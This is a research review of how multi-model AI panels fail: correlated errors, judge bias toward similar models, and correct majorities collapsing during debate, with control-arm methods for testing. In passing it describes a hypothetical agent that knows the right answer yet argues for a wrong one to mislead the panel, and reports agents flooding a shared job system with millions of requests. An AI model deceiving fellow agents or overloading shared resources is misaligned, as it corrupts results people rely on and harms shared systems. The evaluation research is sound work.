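# Failure modes of multi-model deliberation and how to test for them

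## How AI models deliberate and what counts as a failure

In multi-model deliberation, several AI language models see one another's answers or reasons before they settle on an answer as a group. Each participant, called an agent, is a running copy of a model with its own instructions and record of the conversation. The agents that deliberate together form a panel. Most researchers call the procedure multi-agent debate, although the agents rarely have to take opposite sides. The idea is that one agent may notice another's mistake. Experiments since 2023 have found that this sometimes happens, but also that panels sometimes answer worse after deliberating than before.

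*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) introduced multi-agent debate in the form that most later studies copy. It reported gains over a single agent in arithmetic, factual questions and writing biographies. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes this method from an older use of the word "debate". Since 2018, researchers have studied models that argue against each other so that a judge can assess answers the judge could not check unaided. That kind of debate is meant for supervision, whereas a deliberating panel produces an answer of its own.

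### The procedure on one question

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) sets out the standard procedure formally, and one of its sample questions is short enough to trace through each step. A man is choosing between two party venues. The first charges a flat $200, plus $5 per guest for food. The second charges $25 per guest, food included. The task is to find the number of guests at which the two venues cost the same. The answer is 10, because 200 + 5 × 10 = 25 × 10. Leaving out the first venue's food charge gives 8.

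Suppose three agents first answer this question without seeing each other's work. Agent A answers 10, while B and C overlook the food and answer 8. The initial majority, the answer most agents give before any discussion, is therefore wrong.

In each round of exchange that follows, every agent receives the question again, along with its own last response, the other two agents' responses, and an instruction to use their reasoning as advice and give an updated answer. (If the messages are too long for a model to read at once, an extra model call summarises them.) In the first round, B reads A's equation, finds the missing food and changes its answer to 10, while C stays at 8. In the second round, C sees that both other agents answered 10 and changes too. After a fixed number of rounds, two in Wynn and colleagues' experiments, the majority final answer becomes the panel's answer, here 10.

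This panel's majority went from wrong to right, which is called a correction. The same rules also allow a collapse, in which the majority goes from right to wrong, because the instruction doesn't specify when an agent should keep its answer.

Deliberation can end in a simple vote, but *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) also describes panels that talk until they reach consensus and panels that weight each vote by the agent's stated confidence. In one comparison it covers, weighted votes did slightly better than equal ones after the researchers calibrated the confidence figures. Other designs hand the discussion to a judge model, which picks an answer, or to a moderator, which writes a summary.

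Panels also differ in their members. A uniform panel uses the same model for every agent, so its agents differ only in their instructions or through randomness in text generation. A mixed panel uses different models. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed discussions and found that uniform panels had more trouble recovering from errors, while mixed panels had more trouble communicating. They attribute this to copies of one model coordinating easily but sharing blind spots.

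In an open discussion, all agents have equal standing and read one another's messages. In a hierarchy, one agent assigns the work, collects the results and writes the answer, and the other agents may never see one another's messages. Pitre and colleagues found that hierarchy reduced how much answers swung back and forth between rounds but did not lower the overall failure rate.

### Products that use several agents

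Commercial systems of 2026 mix these elements. Among them, a mode of the Grok model comes closest to open discussion. xAI's documentation page *Multi Agent*, updated in November 2026, describes 4 or 16 agents that discuss a query and a leader agent that writes up the result. The system returns only the leader's tool calls and final answer in readable form, so a customer cannot tell from them whether the other agents agreed.

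Microsoft offers two multi-model arrangements in Researcher, the research assistant in its Copilot software. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes both. In Critique, one model drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it. In Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report, and a judge model then summarises where the two reports agree and diverge. Microsoft's support page for Council mentions no exchange between the two models, so Council is a panel without discussion.

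OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide describes a hierarchy in which a root agent delegates parts of a task to subagents, waits for their results and combines them. In an OpenAI code example, three agents review the same change to a program, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests, and the system reconciles any conflicting findings.

### Why a group might do better than one agent

The hope rests partly on a 1785 result by the French mathematician Condorcet, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Condorcet considered a jury that chooses between two verdicts by majority vote. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors err independently, then the majority's chance of being right grows with the size of the jury and approaches certainty.

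If three agents are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives 93.8% for 14 such agents. Majority voting lowers accuracy when agents are usually wrong. If three agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

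Disagreement on a panel is normal even when its advisers are accurate. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but there are still at least two votes on each side in about 61% of cases.

Applying the arithmetic to a deliberating panel requires two assumptions. One is that the agents' errors are independent, which Sasahara and colleagues note is rarely true of real AI advisers. If three agents always failed on the same questions, their vote would be right 70% of the time, no better than one agent alone. The vote would also look more trustworthy than it was, because a user cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one.

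The other assumption is that discussion does not damage the votes. Condorcet's jurors vote without influencing one another, whereas deliberating agents are designed to be open to influence from one another's answers. Discussion then improves on the initial vote only if it produces more corrections than collapses, and theorists disagree about whether to expect that. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models an agent as holding a probability for the correct answer and adjusting it after each round. The paper proves that this probability stays the same on average, so nearly all the gain comes from the vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with one by Hu and colleagues, who treat the agents' answers as evidence about a hidden concept and prove that, under certain conditions, debate can beat the initial majority. Whether debate helps depends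 largely on how agents revise their answers. In the *Debate or Vote* model, they update by counting their neighbours' answers, whereas Agent B in the party example checked an equation. How often real models do each has to be measured by experiment.

### Four control arms

A discussion fails when something simpler would have done better. Experimenters establish this with control arms, which are comparison runs that each leave out one factor. Four are relevant here.

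The simplest baseline for judging deliberation is one agent answering once. For a panel of different models, the fair baseline is the strongest member, and this choice can determine whether deliberation appears to help. Wynn and colleagues gave multiple-choice exam questions to a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three small models from 2023 and 2024. Discussion raised the panel's accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

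In a second arm, an agent revises alone. It receives the same request to reconsider but sees only its own earlier answer. Models often change their answers just because they are asked again, and without this arm the experimenter would attribute those changes to the discussion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran five copies of GPT-4o on questions where the copies had disagreed, and 37% of answers changed with no information from the other agents. As a further check, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, showed agents the reasoning of others about different problems, to separate the effect of the messages' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

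Microsoft's evidence for Critique shows why this arm matters. The company reports that Critique, which uses two models, scored 2.58 points higher on factual accuracy than single-model Researcher across 100 research tasks. The same model reviewing its own draft might have produced part of that gain, but Microsoft's post includes no figure for that.

The third arm is a vote without discussion, using as many responses as the debate. Three agents that answer and then revise twice generate nine responses, so the fair comparison is a vote among nine separate answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made this comparison with 23 small open models. Averaged over four sets of questions, a single agent scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the nine-answer vote 84.8%. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) as the vote, because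 the agents had to keep rereading one another's responses. Across 80 panels that mixed different models, discussion scored about one point below a vote among the same models. The study used small models because they still make enough mistakes to measure, and larger ones may behave differently.

In the last arm, which picks the best single answer, the experimenter uses the known solution to check whether any agent produced it at any point. A real system wouldn't have the solution, so this arm serves as an upper bound, and the gap between it and a panel's score shows how often an agent found the right answer but the panel didn't choose it as its final answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna used panels of ten copies of a small model and found gaps of up to 32.3 percentage points. The gap can overstate this failure on multiple-choice questions, because ten agents guessing at random among four options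 would include the right one 94% of the time.

Hao and colleagues ran most of these conditions on the same 4,900 exam questions. In the revise-alone condition, all five agents reconsidered their answers separately and then voted.

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Five agents, vote without discussion | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Five agents, each revising alone, then a vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
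| Five agents see one another's answers, then vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Five agents see answers and reasoning, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The full discussion scored more than two points higher than a single agent and more than one point higher than the plain vote. It scored no higher than agents that reconsidered alone, and it used 57% more tokens than they did. A study that compared it only with the single agent and the plain vote would have reported a success.

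A deliberation failure is a result worse than a specified control arm's. If the panel does worse than one agent, using a panel was a mistake. If it also does worse than agents revising alone, or than a vote using the same amount of compute, the exchange between agents probably caused the failure. Panels normally do worse than the best single answer, but a gap that widens as the agents talk is informative.

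### Three families of failure, and what accuracy hides

Systematic error occurs when agents that are all trying to answer correctly share a mistake, abandon a right answer or miss evidence that only one of them has. Manipulation occurs when one participant draws the others towards a false answer or a bad practice, on purpose or by example. Cultural distortion occurs when the agents represent different cultures or work in different languages, and the discussion misstates their viewpoints or makes them seem more alike than they are.

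These failures can produce the same final score but need different fixes. Suppose the panel answers 8 to the party question, when the correct answer is 10. All three agents may have overlooked the food from the beginning. Two may have had 10 and given way to the third. Or one may have known that the answer was 10 and argued for 8 anyway. The first failure calls for a different model, the second for a different rule about revising answers, and the third for protection against a dishonest agent.

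Averages hide even more, because gains and losses cancel. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was the same whether agents revised alone or held the full discussion, yet between the two conditions 107 majority answers changed from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports the same pattern in other models, with debate barely ahead of voting on average and many wins and losses offsetting each other. A low score can even come from a fault in the experimental setup. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points. They then noticed that the messages had silently exceeded the models' input limit, and fixing this brought debate level with voting.

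A correct answer does not prove that the discussion was sound. Pitre and colleagues had 500 successful discussions labelled for errors without revealing the outcome to the labeller, and 91.2% contained at least one. Reasoning errors were about as common in successful discussions as in failed ones. The failed discussions differed mostly in that the agents did not recover from their errors.

Accuracy can't be measured on questions that have no correct answer. Qian gave panels of two or three agents 50 such survey questions on political and social issues and varied the tone in which the agents had to reply. Under friendly instructions, between 70.7% and 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, depending on the panel. Under hostile instructions, the range was 9.5% to 19.3%. Yet the agents ended on the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons. The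 messages gave the appearance of consensus in one condition and conflict in the other, although the discussion had almost no effect on the final answers.

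## Different models that make the same mistakes

Discussion corrects an error most easily when at least one agent doesn't share it. If all three agents in the party example overlook the food and answer 8, each then reads two messages that support its mistake. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this kind of problem monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. The agents are wrong from the start, so this failure can occur without discussion changing the majority answer.

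Even models from competing companies share many of their errors, which limits how much using different models can help.

### Measuring the overlap

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong, using the published answers behind two leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

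Some of the models that most often gave the same wrong answers had no obvious connection to each other. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions but subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), is

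(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.8133. If the two actually agree on 90% of questions, they score (0.9 − 0.8133) / (1 − 0.8133) = 0.46. A score of 0 means that they agree as often as independent models would. The full version of the score uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two nearly undecided models don't count as completely disagreeing just because they slightly favor different options.

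Both measures assume that chance errors spread evenly, although many questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter baseline for each pair of models by using the other models' answers to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. Among 18 models from six families (sets of related models from one developer), they found pairs that failed together, or chose the same wrong option, more often than this baseline predicts. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models in these pairs.

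The stricter baseline helps determine whether two models are unusually alike. It matters less to someone who only wants a panel to be right, because if most of the models pick the same wrong option, it wins the vote whatever the reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

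### How many votes a panel really has

A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of voters. For n agents whose votes have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance σ², the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between votes multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so n correlated votes count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five agents at ρ = 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, and ten count as about 1.8. However many agents there are, the count can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 at this correlation.

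The number of effective votes describes the variance of the average vote and doesn't directly give the panel's accuracy. In two imaginary panels of three agents, every agent is right 70% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, so each panel has 1.5 effective votes. The panels differ in how their errors are distributed across questions.

| | All three right | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority right |
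|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 49.0% | 31.5% | 0% | 19.5% | 80.5% |
| Panel B | 59.5% | 0% | 31.5% | 9.0% | 59.5% |

Panel A beats three independent agents, whose majority would be right 78.4% of the time, while Panel B does worse than one of its members alone. Pairwise correlation can't distinguish the two panels because the accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often most members are wrong together.

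In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models like them could never raise the total above about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the panel scored about 94%.

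When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had voted independently. The ambiguity of some items doesn't fully explain this result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46.

Other tasks give similar figures. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a related calculation and finds that 17 models that answer questions about images amount to 2.86 effective votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, those three models amount to about 1.2 effective votes.

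In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so no vote among their answers could have solved those 17. This joint failure rate of 5.2% is about two and a half times what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations.

On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, there was no question that every model failed. After Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, there were 10 questions out of 79 that every model failed. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide shared ignorance, since in a large pool some model will probably guess right.

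### Copies of one model

A panel of copies of one model starts from a worse position than a panel of different models. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from one model. However many copies vote, they are equivalent to at most 1.9 independent votes at the lowest correlation and 1.03 at the highest. As copies are added, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. This corrects occasional errors on questions the model usually gets right, but makes the panel more consistently wrong on questions the model usually gets wrong.

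*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments in which 53 people each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

Designers often try to create variety by giving copies of one model different roles. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) gave three copies of Qwen2.5-14B the roles of methodical solver, sceptical verifier and concise expert, and had them answer 100 school mathematics questions. Patel then converted each agent's written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the vectors. Their average similarity was 0.888, where 1 means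 two vectors point in the same direction. The three vectors spanned the equivalent of 2.17 independent directions out of a possible 3.

This is weaker evidence than a count of shared errors, because two texts about the same problem will resemble each other even if one contains a mistake. The similarity score also depends on the tool used to make the vectors, and rose to 0.908 with a different one. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that giving a copy of a model a new job title makes it reason independently.

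Copies of a model also make similar choices when there is no correct answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running the same model all began building a game at once. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to make something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

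A repeated branch name is a nuisance, but the same tendency can overload a shared resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

These observations come from Anthropic's own experiments, which had no comparison group of people or of mixed models. Anthropic expects agents outside the experiments to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and contexts and presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

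### What mixing model families changes

Replacing copies with different models lowers the error correlation. In one of Chen's comparisons, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, while six different models of roughly similar accuracy had 0.42. For a panel of three, that drop raises the number of effective votes from 1.2 to 1.6.

Choosing those models from different families adds less, as the following error correlations show. The last row comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which trained simple classifiers to detect whether a model treats a claim as true from its internal activity.

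| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models comparing sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, 15 models on mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, 15 models on harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones*, 17 models on images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, 15 open models on factual claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Models from the same family are always more correlated on average than models from different families, but family doesn't reliably predict how correlated a particular pair will be. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families left 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 expected from seven models with the original average correlation.

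Lower correlation may not even reduce the number of shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues express the rate at which two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims by itself. If both rates are 20% and ρ is 0.36, the models jointly accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the partner from another family accepts 25% of false claims, the joint rate goes back up to 9.5%, and most of the benefit is gone.

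With one type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the rates were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

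Chen's voting experiments had similar results. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points below it on easier ones, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When the models had similar accuracy, three answers from different models beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. On competition mathematics, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Mixing models can therefore lose more points when their accuracy differs than it gains when their accuracy is similar.

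### Whether overlap grows with capability

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for shared developers. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, while sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, which they sorted into five groups by accuracy, comparing each model only with models from other developers in its group. The models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

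Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and there is less evidence on newer ones. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares how models score the same texts on several measures. In the main set-up, replacing an OpenAI and a Google model with their September 2026 successors raised the correlation between their scores only from 0.91 to 0.92. Agreement rose more when the models had to count specific details in a text, but the newer models also counted more accurately. Measuring only agreement would have made this improvement look like shared error.

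Models can also make fewer errors overall while sharing a larger proportion of them. Suppose two models both fail on the same 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those. Their successors both fail on only 10%, but give the same wrong answer on 80% of those. Identical wrong answers have fallen from 15% of all questions to 8%, but a user who relies on disagreement as a warning would now notice only a fifth of the joint failures, down from half.

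### When one model judges another

Shared errors also matter when a judge model picks the panel's answer, since a judge with the same misconception will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it gave them credit for mistakes it had also made. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

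Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on written answers from 39 models, without giving the judges the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

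Such favouritism is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's answers simply for being better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, addressed this by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. In 9,312 judgments by four families of open models, answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. No judge rated its own answers. Comparing how one judge treats different families would have been simpler, but it would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

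Familiarity may be part of the cause. In Awuni and colleagues' analysis, judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for this shrank the family effect by 61%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that familiarity isn't the whole cause, because judges on a coding test still favoured their own answers when the comparison included only highly predictable text.

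The bias also appears when models judge medical answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher on average than judges from other families did. That average includes answers the judge itself wrote, so it mixes family preference with self-preference.

Kuai and colleagues found that the more a judge's mistakes overlapped with another model's on one set of exam questions, the more readily it approved that model's wrong answers on a different set (a correlation of about 0.5). Giving less weight to judges whose errors overlapped raised the accuracy of a three-judge panel from 84.7% to 88.2%, barely more than the 88.1% from weighting judges on accuracy alone.

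### Testing for shared errors

A test for shared errors has to come before the agents exchange any messages. Otherwise the experimenter can't tell whether two agents started with the same mistake or one picked it up from the other. Each agent answers the same questions separately. For every pair of agents, the experimenter then finds the questions both got wrong and calculates how often their wrong answers match.

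The rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong needs a chance baseline. If each model picks uniformly at random among the wrong answers to a question with k options, they match with probability 1/(k − 1), or 33% for four options. A stricter baseline uses the choices of models outside the pair. If those models, when wrong, choose the three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, two independent models with the same tendencies would match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%. An observed match rate of 60% is far above the first baseline but only slightly above the second. This would mean that the pair shares a mistake common to most models, and that replacing one of the two with another typical model would probably not help.

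The experimenter should also count how often a majority of the panel fails together and how often every member does, since neither can be calculated from pairwise figures. Written answers are better than multiple choice for this. If every model gives the same answer and it is marked wrong, the experimenter should check the answer key. In Kohli's data, the effective number of votes settled after about 200 questions, but failures of the whole panel are rarer, so measuring them takes more questions.

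Many real tasks have no answer key. For these, Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite (for instance, "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72") and ask each model about the two separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and the experimenter can count such cases without knowing which claim is true.

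The count is a minimum, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one are consistent, so the check misses them. Among the models' written verdicts, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, after the researchers corrected for the models' general tendency to answer yes. A low count may therefore mean only that the models are consistent in their mistakes.

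## Discussions that turn a correct majority wrong

Discussion can also cause a collapse, in which a correct majority becomes wrong. Suppose that in the party example agents A and B correctly answer 10, and only C overlooks the food and answers 8. If B then reads C's solution and changes to 8, the majority is wrong. A collapse can only happen on questions that the panel would have answered correctly by voting before the discussion.

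Collapses are easy to overlook because corrections on other questions offset them in the overall score. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, therefore counted the two separately. They had three copies of a model answer multiple-choice exam questions and discuss them for three rounds, then compared the majority answer before and after. Three copies of the Chinese model GLM-4.6 gave these results on 200 questions:

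| | Right after discussion | Wrong after discussion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before discussion | 146 preserved | 6 collapses | 152 |
| Wrong before discussion | 5 corrections | 43 unrepaired | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The discussion changed whether the majority was right on 11 of the 200 questions. It corrected a wrong majority on 5 and turned a correct majority wrong on 6 (collapses). Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5% because the change in accuracy is corrections minus collapses, divided by the number of questions, or (5 − 6) / 200.

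Of the 152 majorities that started out correct, 3.9% collapsed, while 10.4% of the 48 wrong ones recovered. If p is the share of majorities that start out correct, c the collapse rate and k the correction rate, discussion raises accuracy only when (1 − p)k is greater than pc, or equivalently when p is below k / (k + c). For this panel the threshold is about 73%, and it started at 76%, so discussion slightly lowered its accuracy. An accurate panel has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix, so discussion helps it only if the collapse rate is very low.

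A small net gain in accuracy can also hide much larger losses. When Mistral Small 4 discussed 198 graduate-level science questions, 20 of its 120 correct majorities turned wrong. Discussion also corrected 21 other answers, so accuracy rose by half a percentage point.

### How often collapses happen

Across 6,925 debates with six models, Li and colleagues recorded 253 collapses. Three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B) took part in most of the debates and produced 248 of the collapses. In 149 cases, the majority first became wrong in round one, when the agents first saw one another's answers. Another 47 collapses began in round two and 57 in round three. Stopping after one round would have prevented the 104 later collapses, but also any later corrections.

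How often agents change their answers is a poor guide to how often they collapse from a correct majority to a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate during debate (0.71 and 0.73), but Sonnet lost 2.15% of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8.46%. Sonnet's rate comes from only two collapses in 93 correct majorities, and its 95% interval, 0.6% to 7.5%, slightly overlaps Llama's. With a collapse rate of 2% and an initial accuracy of 75%, an experimenter needs about 2,000 questions to observe 30 collapses.

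A capable model can still lose correct majorities during debate. In 500 debates, Claude Haiku 4.5 started with a correct majority on 82.2% of questions, more than Sonnet, but lost 11.19% of those majorities, more than Llama.

### Predicting which models collapse

Li and colleagues also tested whether a screen that involves no discussion can predict a model's collapse rate. A model answers a question alone and then faces eight separate challenges, most of which favor a randomly chosen wrong answer. The challenges come in four strengths, from a vague suggestion to a flat statement that the model's reasoning contains a fundamental error. Each strength appears once by itself and once with a note that most other experts agree. The flip rate is the share of challenges after which the model changes its answer. On 200 questions, the full screen takes 16,200 model responses, compared with roughly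 3,000 for the debates themselves. A lighter version takes 1,800.

To avoid counting closely related models as independent evidence, the researchers averaged 14 models into seven families:

| Family | Flip rate | Rank | Correct majorities that collapsed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11.3% | 1 | 0.0% | 1 |
| Google | 28.8% | 2 | 0.3% | 2 |
| OpenAI | 34.6% | 3 | 1.5% | 3 |
| Anthropic | 45.0% | 4 | 2.2% | 4 |
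| Phi | 46.9% | 5 | 10.2% | 6 |
| Qwen | 69.9% | 6 | 25.1% | 7 |
| Meta | 77.4% | 7 | 8.5% | 5 |

The rank correlation between the two rates is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a family's two ranks and n is the number of families. The first four families have the same rank on both measures, Phi's and Qwen's ranks each differ by one place, and Meta's differ by two. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/336 = 0.893. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time.

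Initial accuracy predicts collapse almost as well as the flip rate, with a correlation of −0.821, and takes no extra work to measure. After the researchers controlled for it, the flip rate's correlation fell to 0.767 and was no longer statistically significant. The two predictors ranked the models differently in 26 of the 91 pairs. The flip rate was right in 14 of those pairs and initial accuracy in 11, with one tie. When the researchers extended the analysis to 11 families, the adjusted correlation was 0.597, again not significant.

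The Qwen figure is also too high. Four of the six Qwen models ran in a reasoning mode, and most of their responses stopped before giving a final answer, probably because of a length limit. With that mode switched off, their collapse rates dropped from 22–48% to 2–7%. The correlation across families remained high, at 0.929, but across the 14 individual models it fell from 0.860 to 0.623. Those 14 did not include Haiku 4.5, whose high accuracy and high collapse rate would have counted against initial accuracy as a predictor.

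The screen can help a developer decide which models to examine more closely. It works less well for individual questions. For those, the simplest warning sign is disagreement among the agents' first answers. In nine sets of 200 debates, a question that collapsed had more initial disagreement than one that didn't in about 88% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The corresponding figure for the average flip rate was 71%.

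### Preventing collapses without losing corrections

An obvious safeguard is to freeze the answer, which means returning the initial majority whatever the discussion concludes. Li and colleagues scored such rules on saved debates with

U = (w₁ × collapses prevented) − (w₂ × corrections lost),

where w₁ and w₂ express how much the user cares about each. With equal weights, U divided by the number of debates is the change in accuracy. Freezing every debate among four open models gave the following results:

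| Model | Debates | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 | 98 | −12 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 | 174 | −62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 | 461 | −411 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 | 71 | −68 |
| Total | 6,525 | 251 | 804 | −553 |

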